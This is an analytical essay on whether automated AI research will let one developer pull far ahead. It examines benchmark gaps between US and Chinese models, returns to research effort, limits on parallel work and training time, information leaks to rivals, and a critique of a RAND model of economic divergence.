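Judgements about which developers have fallen behind go out of date quickly. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay from the second quarter of 2026, held that only five companies could afford to build a frontier model. It described OpenAI and Anthropic as setting the pace, and Google, Meta and xAI as spending the money without success. By December, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were tied on the Intelligence Index, three points behind Fable 5.2. Meta had led one of the nine tests in October.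 A treaty drafted in the spring to cover only OpenAI and Anthropic would have left out Google.

Developers are harder to compare on computing power than on test scores. Second Thoughts estimates that Google has almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, and cites an estimate that OpenAI has contracted for twice as much future data-centre capacity as Anthropic. It also says that American export controls have left China severely short of chips, and that many Chinese data centres contain smuggled ones. These comparisons don't give any company's or country's percentage share, and smuggling makes China's share particularly hard to establish.

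Chip ownership would be an imperfect guide anyway, because developers can use one another's hardware. According to the same essay, xAI was handing its Colossus 1 data centre over to Anthropic. The owner of a large share of the world's chips may therefore rent them to frontier developers without being one itself.

### Whether automation is already widening the gap

Qi, an AI entrepreneur, argued in December 2026 that the United States was pulling ahead again and that automated research might be an important reason. Qi said Chinese companies had caught up quickly through efficient engineering, open publication and distillation, and cited Epoch AI figures that put China's best models about seven months behind on average, and only four at times. But American companies, Qi argued, were now restricting access to their models while using them to build better ones, so less knowledge was getting out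 and the companies were keeping more of its benefit.

Qi's main evidence for automation is METR's estimate that Anthropic has been improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace. But Qi concedes that there is not yet enough evidence to show a lasting difference in research speed.

The index scores provide little support for the claim. The gap between the best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro grew by 15 points between 23 October and early December. The change of test added nine points, over four days in which neither model changed. The release of Fable 5.2 added another seven, and a slight rise in Kimi's score reduced the gap by one.

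Qi anticipates part of this objection and replies that the new tests are better because they measure whether a model can finish difficult engineering and scientific work. That is a good reason to think China was further behind than the old index suggested, but it isn't evidence that the gap grew, because a better test would have shown much of the same gap in September.

The timing of releases could account for the other six points. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, about 14 weeks apart. At that pace its next model would arrive in late January 2027, whereas Fable 5.2 came out in November. A single Chinese model cut the gap on the index from 16 points in June to 3 in July. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe such cycles over a longer period, in which a leading company makes an advance, others work out how it did so, and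 the gap closes until the next advance. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that in each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. Three eras give only two comparisons, however, and by the time a follower matches an era's first model, the leader usually has a better one.

A better test of Qi's claim is whether the gap in ability has grown on one unchanged scale. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the frontier by Raschka's method when it came out in January 2025. If the frontier now moves twice as fast, a 65-day lag is the same gap in ability, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. If the frontier moves 1.4 times as fast, which is METR's lower estimate, the same gap is 93 days, so Kimi would have been closer to the frontier than DeepSeek-R1 was. This compares only two models, from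 different companies, but it suggests that faster progress had not yet left the best follower further behind at release.

Tighter restrictions on access to Claude are the hardest rival explanation to rule out. If Chinese developers relied on Claude's outputs for training, losing access would widen the gap even if automation had no effect. Anthropic reported large-scale copying in February and September 2026 and introduced new technical barriers. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after the second report and had a shorter lag than its predecessor, but Moonshot may have collected its training data earlier. Models that Chinese developers train entirely after the restrictions will be better evidence. How much distillation helped these developers is also disputed.

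The leaders also had advantages before AI could do much research. Second Thoughts attributes the long run of success at OpenAI and Anthropic to early wins that attracted money, customers and skilled staff, which then led to more wins. This process also compounds and would produce a similar pattern in the scores. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told Lambert (2026) that the figures the companies had published by September were not very strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent.

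Between late October and early December, Google went from 8 points behind the leader to 3, while Moonshot went from 12 points behind to 18. Google's gain doesn't fit the idea that one company is pulling away from all the others. If automation caused both changes, it was helping several American companies at once. The same pattern could come from better access to chips, or from Google having released a new model when Moonshot had not.

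### Unreleased models

All these measurements compare models that outsiders can use, but the concentration prediction depends on the systems that leading companies use for their own research. Some of those systems are never released publicly. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) pointed out that independent testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. Even scores for public models can be hard to interpret. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, a safety mechanism sent about 8% of the tasks to an older and weaker model, so the published score combines results from both models.

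The lag that matters for research is the public lag, plus the time the leader kept its model private, minus the time the follower did. For example, if Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 three months before releasing it, and Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro for one month before selling access, Moonshot's public lag of 52 days would become a research lag of about 112 days. These holding times are invented, and companies rarely disclose the real ones.

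Holding times may also lengthen as automation advances, because a company has more reason to keep its best model to itself if that model makes its own researchers much faster. The public lag could then shrink while the real lag grew, because followers would be catching up with products the leader no longer used for its own work. For example, Moonshot might match Anthropic's best public model within days and still be a year behind the model Anthropic's researchers were using.

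## Why a research lead might compound

A private model keeps a company ahead only if it helps to build the next one sooner. If the next model speeds up its successor by even more, the company's lead compounds. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design even better machines. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asked how this loop would affect a race between developers.

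Bostrom argues that whether one developer pulls far ahead depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the lag between the leader and its nearest rival. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past races for strategic technologies, the lag ran from a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, for example, while the United States launched a satellite less than four months after Sputnik. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts many years, several developers will go through it together. If it lasts somewhere in between, either outcome is possible. A developer that went through takeoff alone might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically.

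*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a stronger version of the idea, common among people who expect such an outcome. On this view, once AI systems do all the research, any lead can only grow, and at an increasing rate, so even a small one becomes insurmountable.

The argument has four steps: the best model supplies the best research labour, its developer keeps that labour to itself, the resulting research speeds up further research, and rivals can't get the gains in time.

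### The best researchers, working for one company

A developer's chips limit how many copies of a model it can run, while the model determines how good each copy is. Two developers with the same chips could therefore run similar numbers of AI researchers that differ in quality. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If so, a small edge in a model's ability could become a large edge in research.

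But the model with the best overall scores may not be the best at AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the narrow abilities that help improve AI algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. The narrow abilities could improve quickly without the broad ones, because a computer can immediately check whether a training program runs faster. A company could then have a large lead in automated research without having much better products, or a lead in products that did little for its research.

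Companies already spend heavily on their own AI labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share could still be small, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on its size.

The second step, keeping the labour in-house, is easier when the researchers are AIs than when they are human. Human researchers take what they know to rivals or start new ones, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. AIs presumably won't be tempted to do the same, according to Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

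A company that keeps its best model private gives up revenue that could buy chips. It may be able to do without that revenue for a while. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors, rather than customers, pay for most of what leading developers spend. Those investors might tolerate a delay if they expected the next model to be worth much more.

### When research speeds itself up

The third step depends on a single number, the returns to research effort, or r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software here means everything that goes into an AI system except the chips, including algorithms, data and training methods. Doubling cumulative research effort makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

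Call the level of software efficiency A and cumulative research effort R. The definition of r then gives

A ∝ R^r, or equivalently R ∝ A^(1/r)

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort added each month is proportional to A. Dividing this new effort by all the effort so far gives the growth rate of R, which is proportional to A ÷ A^(1/r). Software efficiency grows r times as fast as R in percentage terms, and r is a constant, so

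growth rate of A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and efficiency keeps doubling at a steady pace. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the supply of researchers.

This version assumes that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time doubles the speed of progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues use a more general version, in which λ measures how much extra researchers add when they work in parallel and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and r is λ ÷ β. Setting λ to 1 gives the simpler version.

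The model mainly describes growth in the number of researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a "labour explosion", since A measures efficiency and nothing in the equations makes individual researchers cleverer. Ord suggests treating the result as something of a lower bound, because real developers could increase both the number of researchers and their ability.

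### Two developers three months apart

In a simple example, two developers have the same chips and methods, and both have fully automated their research. The leader starts three months before the follower, and nothing leaks between them. Software efficiency initially doubles every six months. Eth and Davidson estimate this rate for language models in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by taking the midpoint between an eight-month doubling time for training efficiency and a halving time of about four months for the cost of running a model.

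The table shows how many times more efficient the leader's software is than the follower's.

| Time since the leader started | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 18 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 16 |

The follower retraces the leader's path three months later, so the leader's advantage is always the progress it made in the past three months. This advantage grows when progress accelerates and shrinks when progress slows down. The claim that any gap can only grow is therefore true only if r is above 1.

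Even then, only the capability gap compounds. The lag stays at three months throughout the table.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's capabilities index. A 16-fold advantage is therefore worth about 18 points, or more than a year of progress at the 2026 pace. The advantage is worth only about 2 points if r is 1, and about 1 point if r is 0.7.

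The exact figure of 16 means little, however, because the results change very quickly just before month 26, when the equations with r at 1.5 make software infinitely efficient. The leader is 8 times ahead in month 23 and 69 times ahead in month 25. The timing is more informative. The leader is only 1.8 times ahead after a year, so somebody watching the gap would have little warning of how much it was about to widen.

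### Estimates of r

Diminishing returns are the most common objection to the third step. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has required more and more researchers because the easy discoveries come first. But r already includes this effect, so diminishing returns will prevent acceleration only if r is below 1 for AI software.

Chan, Winter and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for three fields, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

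Using averages of these estimates, Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that fully automated research would reach ten times its present pace in about a year and a half. The first doubling of efficiency would take four and a half months, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. But the averages also imply that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, which is hard to believe because researchers often duplicate one another's work. If doubling the number of researchers exactly doubled the pace, and r stayed the same, research would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast as it is now.

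The data behind r are also poor. Ho and Whitfill estimated research effort from the number of people publishing papers in a field. Developers' computing power grew quickly over the same years, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from more chips, which would make r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make r too low. Limited compute for experiments could matter more than either bias. If experiments count as much as labour, as in Cotra's formula, and the stock of chips stays fixed, r falls by half, to between 0.6 and 0.95.

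Davidson and Houlden tried to allow for this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They lowered r for limits on compute, raised it because AI researchers become smarter as well as more numerous, and settled on a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They then simulated a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its stock of chips stays constant. More than three years of progress at recent rates happened in under a year in about 60% of the simulations, and more than ten years of progress did in about 20%. Davidson and Houlden warn against trusting the exact numbers, which depend partly on guesswork.

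Their simulations also include a one-off jump in the speed of software progress when automation arrives, before any compounding, to between 2 and 32 times the recent rate, with a median of 8. Such a jump can produce a large gap on its own. Suppose that r is exactly 1 and that full automation makes each developer's software progress eight times faster, with the follower again automating three months after the leader. Software that used to double every six months now doubles about every three weeks, so the three-month lag grows to four doublings. The leader is then 16 times ahead, as in the last row of the table, although its lead never compounds.

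### Whether the loop already sustains itself

In these estimates, AI systems do all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could keep accelerating while people still do part of the work. They multiply three quantities: the return to research effort, the gain in ability from more efficient software, and the gain in research effort from a more able model. If the product is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating on its own.

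They take the return to research effort as 1 and estimate the second quantity from Epoch AI's index. Each extra point on the index would then have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the Claude model of February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI saved engineers any time. By April 2026, staff Anthropic surveyed said Claude made them four times as productive. That is very probably too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point.

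This result is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on r, which is assumed to be 1. With Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9, the threshold falls to between 13% and 8%, so 9% might be enough. The gain per point has also been rising, so an average since early 2025 understates the gain for the latest models. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

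Fast progress alone doesn't show that a lead is compounding. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI research as a loop in which each improvement raises the productivity of later work while further progress gets harder. Improvements compound if the first effect outweighs the second. More money, chips or staff speed up research without changing the balance between the two effects, so a developer can improve its models very quickly without compounding, or start compounding its improvements before anyone notices an acceleration. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace is consistent with compounding or its absence. Detecting a compounding lead would require comparing, across several generations, how much each new model speeds up work on its successor.

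### Work that can't be divided

Even if r is high, a company may not be able to use all the researchers it can run. Trammell argues that adding more researchers at once can't make progress arbitrarily fast, although the standard equations imply that it can. If every engineer in the world joined a robot factory's staff, its productivity would not double in ten minutes, because somebody has to identify improvements, make them and test them, usually several times over.

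AI research has similar limits. Many calculations in a training run can't begin until earlier ones have finished, and extra chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. The number who can usefully work at the same time depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

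The outcome depends on how quickly this technology improves. If it improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual growth law holds. If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than AI software in general, progress accelerates more slowly. If it only sustains ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the pace of research, but the pace won't keep rising.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge, don't need years of education and can read the logs of every experiment. Trammell accepts that switching from human to AI researchers could therefore bring a large one-time gain, but thinks a big enough workforce would eventually hit the next limit. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would.

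A limit of this kind helps the follower in a race between developers. If nobody can coordinate more than a million AI researchers, a leader with chips for ten million gains little over a follower with chips for one million. To gain a larger advantage, the leader would have to coordinate better or have better researchers. Nobody knows where the limit lies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when additional agents stop helping.

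### Tasks that AI can't do

Some parts of research may take much longer to automate than others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency, which is how much work a given amount of compute can do on a task that AI has mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The simple growth law leaves out this distinction. In the paper's model, capability never reaches 100%, so some research tasks are always left for people.

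Even a small share of work that people still do can limit how much a leader gains from faster AI systems. Suppose that a follower's AI systems do 90% of the work at ten times human speed, and people do the other 10%. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 19, including ten days of human work. If the leader's AI systems are twice as fast as the follower's, the same project takes it 14.5 days. Its research is then only 31% faster, and no further increase in the speed of its AI systems can bring the project below ten days.

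The leader would gain just as much if AI systems did 95% of the work at the original speed, which would also cut the project to 14.5 days. The first company to automate one of the remaining tasks could therefore move ahead even if its models were no faster. In late 2026, the most obvious such task was choosing which ideas to pursue, where AI systems were still weak.

Chan, Winter and colleagues reply that bottlenecks needn't prevent acceleration if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. They cite a theoretical result by Davidson and others, but it covers research on both software and chips and shows only that acceleration is possible in principle. They acknowledge that there are no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much those tasks will slow research.

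### The time it takes to train a model

Training also limits the speed of the loop, because a new model can't help with research until its months of training are over. Ord calls the length of one loop the "generation time". The equations above leave it out by treating improvement as continuous.

The shorter each generation is, the more generations a three-month lead covers. If a generation takes three months, the leader is one generation ahead, and its advantage is the improvement from that generation. The gap widens only if each new generation is a bigger improvement than the last. If the generation time falls to one month, the same lead puts the leader three generations ahead.

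Under these conditions, Burtsev's model limits how much a small lead can grow with each generation, however fast the research is. The lead, measured in doublings of efficiency, is multiplied by at most the ratio of the feedback's strength to the growing difficulty of progress. If this ratio is 1.5 and a generation takes three months, a lead of half a doubling (about 1.4-fold) needs at least 15 months to become four doublings (16-fold).

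Developers can shorten the loop by improving a model after its main training run, which takes much less time than training a new one, or by using better methods to reach a given level of ability with less training. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to finish training sooner can't also use that gain to train a better model. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their simulation in which some software progress goes into shorter training runs, and their broad conclusions held.

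Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero, because every way of improving an AI system seems to take some minimum amount of time. If so, software would never become infinitely efficient, unlike in the example, where it does so in month 26. Progress would accelerate while AI systems took over from people and generations got shorter, then settle into steady but much faster growth. The lead would then stop compounding, though it would still be large. Ord expects self-improving AI to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and to make it more likely that the winner takes all.

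### Whether rivals arrive in time

An explosion of progress can also end because there is little left to improve. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a piece of software already uses half of a chip's potential, even the best AI researcher can only double its speed. Other limits may be very distant. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after full automation.

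They assume that r falls steadily, reaching zero at the ceiling. If r starts at their median of 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. Progress would therefore accelerate for the first three to nine doublings and slow down for the remaining 17 to 44. The gap between two developers a fixed time apart would widen during the first phase and narrow during the second.

A low ceiling closes the gap much sooner. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a "bumpy" scenario in which software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down until better chips arrive. In the two-developer example, with r at 1.5, the leader would reach a thousandfold improvement in month 23. The follower would then be at a hundredfold, ten times behind. Three months later it would be level. The leader would have been at least four times ahead for only about four months. (A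 real ceiling would probably slow the leader down gradually, which would make the peak lower.)

A follower with fewer chips than the leader would take longer to catch up. In Gan's model, it would need 12 months, compared with 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader.

Moonshot's recent lag of about two months suggests that rivals would not be far behind. If takeoff lasted a year, several companies would probably have started their own before the first one finished. This is Bostrom's middle case, in which either one winner or several could emerge. A single winner is much more likely if takeoff lasts only days or weeks. Bostrom considered a takeoff that fast plausible, but Davidson and Houlden's simulations suggest it is unlikely. A single winner also becomes more likely if the leader has been hiding a model many months ahead of its products.

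Even so, a follower could be very far behind for a time. In about 40% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, at least three years of progress at today's pace happen within four months. Four months is also the average lag of open-weight models on Epoch AI's index. In those simulations, a rival that followed the same path four months later would at some point be at least three years of progress behind. These odds apply only after full automation, and only if the rival learns nothing from the leader.

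The importance of such a gap depends on what the leader can do before it closes. Selling better software for four months would bring in money but would hardly keep competitors out for good. Chan, Winter and colleagues worry more about military uses, especially in cyberspace, where a state might turn a modest research lead into a decisive one. The leader would have a reason to act quickly, since its advantage might last only until its rivals caught up, and those rivals would have a reason to threaten or attack it before the gap opened.

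## How leaks to rivals offset a growing lead

The calculations so far mostly assume that a follower learns nothing from the leader. But researchers talk, products reveal how they work, and rivals train on one another's outputs, so some of what speeds up the leader speeds up the follower too. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two competing economies and uses θ (theta) for the share of the leader's speed-up that rivals do not obtain.

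### Three gaps

The model has a leading bloc and a following bloc, either of which could be a single country. The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in how good their AI systems are. The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how widely their economies use those systems, and the hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in the chips and data centres available to run them. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader is at twice the follower's level, and 1.39 means four times.

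The technology gap changes each year by

φ + λΔx + βΔz

The first term, φ, is a head start that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. The last term is what the leader learns from wider use of its systems, counting only the use its hardware can support. The middle term contains the feedback coefficient, λ, which determines how the gap affects its own growth.

Once the head start has faded, and leaving deployment aside, the sign of λ determines whether the gap shrinks or grows. If λ is −0.14, the gap halves about every five years as knowledge spreads and the follower imitates the leader. If λ is +0.14, it doubles about every five years because the leader uses its better technology to build even better technology.

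The other two gaps follow similar equations. Better technology widens the deployment gap, imitation and saturated markets narrow it, and a shortage of hardware limits its growth. The hardware gap grows when the richer bloc spends its extra income on chips and shrinks as the other bloc catches up.

### The share of the speed-up that the leader keeps

For the case where AI spreads like earlier technologies, Sytsma relies on studies of how quickly research loses its value, typically about 15% a year. Self-improving AI has no precedent, so for that case Sytsma uses a formula:

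λ = θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4

The 1.4 is the yearly growth rate, in natural logarithms, implied by Forethought's six-month doubling time (about fourfold growth a year). If automated research makes software progress m times as fast, it adds (m − 1) × 1.4 a year. Only a share s of this extra progress improves the overall quality of AI systems, and the leader keeps a fraction θ of that improvement after rivals have copied what they can.

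Sytsma sets m at 4 and s at 0.5. The table shows the result for three values of θ, ignoring deployment.

| θ | λ | Time for the gap to double | What a twofold lead becomes after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 6.6 years | 2.4-fold |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 1.3 years | 7-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 8 months | nearly 300-fold |

(Because the gap is a logarithm, a twofold lead becomes fourfold when the gap doubles.)

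The outcome is therefore extremely sensitive to θ, and nobody has measured it. Sytsma assumes 0.25 for simplicity.

The formula also can't produce a negative number, so it predicts a growing gap even if rivals obtain 99% of the speed-up. But the leader's older advantages would presumably still be eroding. Subtracting 15% a year for that erosion gives a coefficient of about −0.05 when θ is 0.05, so the gap slowly closes. The gap still widens when θ is 0.25 or 0.5. The break-even value of θ is about 0.07, so rivals would have to obtain 93% of the speed-up just to stop the gap from growing. Sytsma meant θ to allow for all imitation, so this subtraction may count some leaks twice, and the true break-even value could be lower.

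On this account, frontier AI development would concentrate if the leader kept even a modest part of its speed-up from automated research, and would spread to many actors only if almost all of that speed-up leaked to rivals.

### Two routes that need no self-improving AI

A lead can also grow when λ is negative, for example through learning from deployment. Wider use produces data and experience, which improve the technology and so encourage still wider use. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by 20% a year on their own. The lead still grows if the effect of use on technology, multiplied by the effect of technology on use, exceeds 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Sytsma lets both effects vary from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence on their size.

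The other way a lead can grow is through reinvestment in hardware. The leader earns more from AI, buys more chips, runs more AI systems, learns from them and earns more again. A chip shortage slows the leader at first but later protects it, because the poorer follower can't afford to expand as quickly. If the technology and hardware gaps would each shrink by 20% a year on their own, and the richer bloc's extra spending on AI hardware reaches about 5% of GDP, the lead grows only when the learning effect is above 0.6, in the upper part of Sytsma's range. Reinvestment therefore needs a lot of learning from use, as well as heavy spending, to widen the lead.

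### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing most of its parameters at random from wide ranges. Investment responded quickly to differences in productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the other half.

About 21% of the runs converged. In another 2,024 runs, just over half the total, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. The remaining 28% counted as divergent because the equations were unstable, but in those runs the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years, a gap few people would call dominance.

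A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but did not make convergence less common. With fast investment, the share of extreme runs rose from 46% to 62% as the head start grew from 3 to 24 months, while the share that converged stayed between 20% and 22%.

In 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme runs, the technology gap reinforced itself (λ was positive). Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and learning from deployment drove only two. Learning from deployment rarely drives a run alone because growing use soon runs into a shortage of chips, after which reinvestment in hardware takes over. A newsletter summary of the report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years when the technology gap reinforces itself and 14.5 years when it doesn't.

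Sytsma then asked whether the follower could still prevent an extreme outcome once the leader was five times richer. A strong policy of denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, which slows both its research and its expansion of hardware. This policy prevented 93% of the extreme outcomes in which λ was negative. When λ was positive, it prevented only 12% and delayed the rest by a little over a year on average. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets did worse, preventing 19% of extreme outcomes when λ was negative and less than 1% when it was positive. Denial worked better when it began earlier, but it still stopped only about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases.

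### How much the ranges decide

These percentages depend heavily on the values Sytsma chose to sample. Sytsma drew the feedback coefficient uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62.5% of runs, or roughly 2,500. With the ranges Sytsma used for the other parameters, a positive coefficient always makes the system unstable, so at most about 37.5% of runs could have converged.

About 78% of the runs with a positive coefficient ended in an extreme gap, compared with about 5% of those with a negative one. If only one draw in ten had been positive and these rates had stayed the same, about 13% of all runs would have been extreme instead of half. Self-reinforcing technology would have been involved in about 60% of the extreme runs instead of 96%. Sytsma says the simulations are not forecasts, and the headline shares should not be read as probabilities.

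The top of the range, 0.5, isn't especially high, however. It is the formula's result with θ at 0.25, rounded down. Using Forethought's median speed-up estimate of 8 instead of 4 would raise the result to about 1.2. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess that software improves about tenfold a year rather than fourfold, which would raise the result to about 0.9 even with a speed-up of 4. So the range may understate convergence and still leave out the fastest divergence.

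Denial also has a weak effect partly because Sytsma defined it as a small change in λ. Even the strong version lowers λ by only 0.06. If λ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, that makes it negative in 12% of cases, the same as the share of outcomes prevented. The match is partly luck, since a policy can keep the gap below 100-fold for 20 years without making λ negative.

By Sytsma's formula, lowering λ by 0.06 is equivalent to lowering θ by about 3 percentage points. If the follower could copy enough to halve θ from 0.25, λ would fall by 0.26, more than four times as much. Sytsma didn't test a policy aimed mainly at copying the leader, so the simulations don't show that a follower can't overcome a self-reinforcing lead.

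### A growth rate used as a feedback coefficient

A more basic problem is that Sytsma uses the formula's result as λ, which the equation multiplies by the gap Δx. The formula gives the difference between the leader's growth rate and the follower's. Because Δx is a logarithm, a constant difference in growth rates adds the same amount to Δx every year, so that difference should be a separate term in the equation, like φ.

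The table shows how much this matters. The leader starts 1.28 times ahead, and the formula's result is 0.5.

| Years | Leader's advantage if 0.5 is a difference in growth rates | Leader's advantage if 0.5 is a feedback coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5-fold | 2-fold |
| 5 | 16-fold | 21-fold |
| 10 | 190-fold | 13 million billion-fold |

Using the number as a feedback coefficient makes the lead too small in the early years and far too large later. By year ten, the lead exceeds even Forethought's highest guess at how much software could ever improve. Correcting the mistake still leaves a 190-fold advantage, so extreme gaps remain possible. But they come from a constant difference in growth rates, which lasts only while the follower lacks automated research. If the follower automates three months after the leader and gets the same speed-up, the leader gains only about 13% from those three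 months, and the gap then stops growing.

A lead reinforces itself only if a bigger lead produces a bigger difference in growth rates. The speed-up, m, measures a single jump, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes from self-sustaining acceleration. Whether acceleration follows the jump depends on r, the returns to research effort.

A better coefficient for two developers with equal chips and fully automated research would be

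λ = software growth rate × (1 − 1/r) − rate at which leaks close the gap

The first part follows from the growth law for automated research, as long as the gap is small. With Sytsma's fourfold speed-up, software grows by 5.6 log units a year. For the second part, leaks in Gan's model close 10.6% of the gap each month, a rate of about 1.3 a year. If r is 1.2, λ is about −0.3 and the gap closes even though research is accelerating. If r is 1.5, λ is about +0.6 and the lead compounds despite the leaks. These numbers are only illustrative, because Gan fitted the leak rate to a scenario and used a different scale of ability, but they show that a lead compounds only if research accelerates faster than leaks can close the gap.

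Gan's leaks are also much faster than any that Sytsma considered. At 10.6% a month, they would halve a gap in six and a half months if nothing else affected it, whereas the fastest convergence in Sytsma's range would take more than two years. Sytsma's figure describes how quickly research in general goes out of date. It may suit whole economies, but it seems too slow for frontier AI, where the best open-weight models have recently been only about four months behind the best closed ones.

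In Gan's model, leaks grow with the gap between leader and follower. If the leader's own research is faster by a constant amount, the gap settles where leaks equal that difference. With Sytsma's values for m and s, the leader's research adds 2.1 a year more than the follower's before any leaks. Gan's leak rate would then hold the leader at about five times the follower's level. The lead would stop growing but not disappear, which fits neither prediction very well.

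### From economic blocs to developers

Sytsma's model measures the income gap between two economies, so it can't show how many developers remain at the frontier. Five American companies could stay level with one another while the United States pulled far ahead of other countries. The model also assumes that AI can do any job a person can, which matters much more for national income than for a contest between research teams.

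The hardware route is probably weaker between developers than between blocs. A country that falls behind has less income to invest, while a company can still raise money from investors or use profits from another business, as Google can. But a developer can spend a far larger share of its income on chips than the 10% of GDP at the top of Sytsma's range.

A developer that sells a model also helps its rivals. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* gives the example of OpenAI using GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A follower with access to GPT-8 could use it to train GPT-9 and take the lead without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. The leader can prevent this by keeping its best model private, but then it can't learn from customers' use of that model. In Sytsma's model, a leader can deploy widely and still leak little, which is harder for a company that sells its best system to the public.

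The effect of secrecy also depends on how long it lasts. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies whose private systems become visible and profitable only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival responds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers the case where every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, as Sytsma's formula implies when θ is zero.

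Companies in 2026 are somewhere in between. Buck and Anders estimate in *How useful is the information you get* that working inside a frontier AI company is about as informative as seeing two and a half months into the future. Their estimate is about information that helps make AI safe, so it is only a rough guide to the value of commercial secrets. They also think companies have few important secrets about algorithms, since open-weight models aren't far behind despite being trained with less compute and worse data. But they add that open-weight developers probably trained on the leaders' outputs, so their algorithms may be further behind than their models' abilities suggest.

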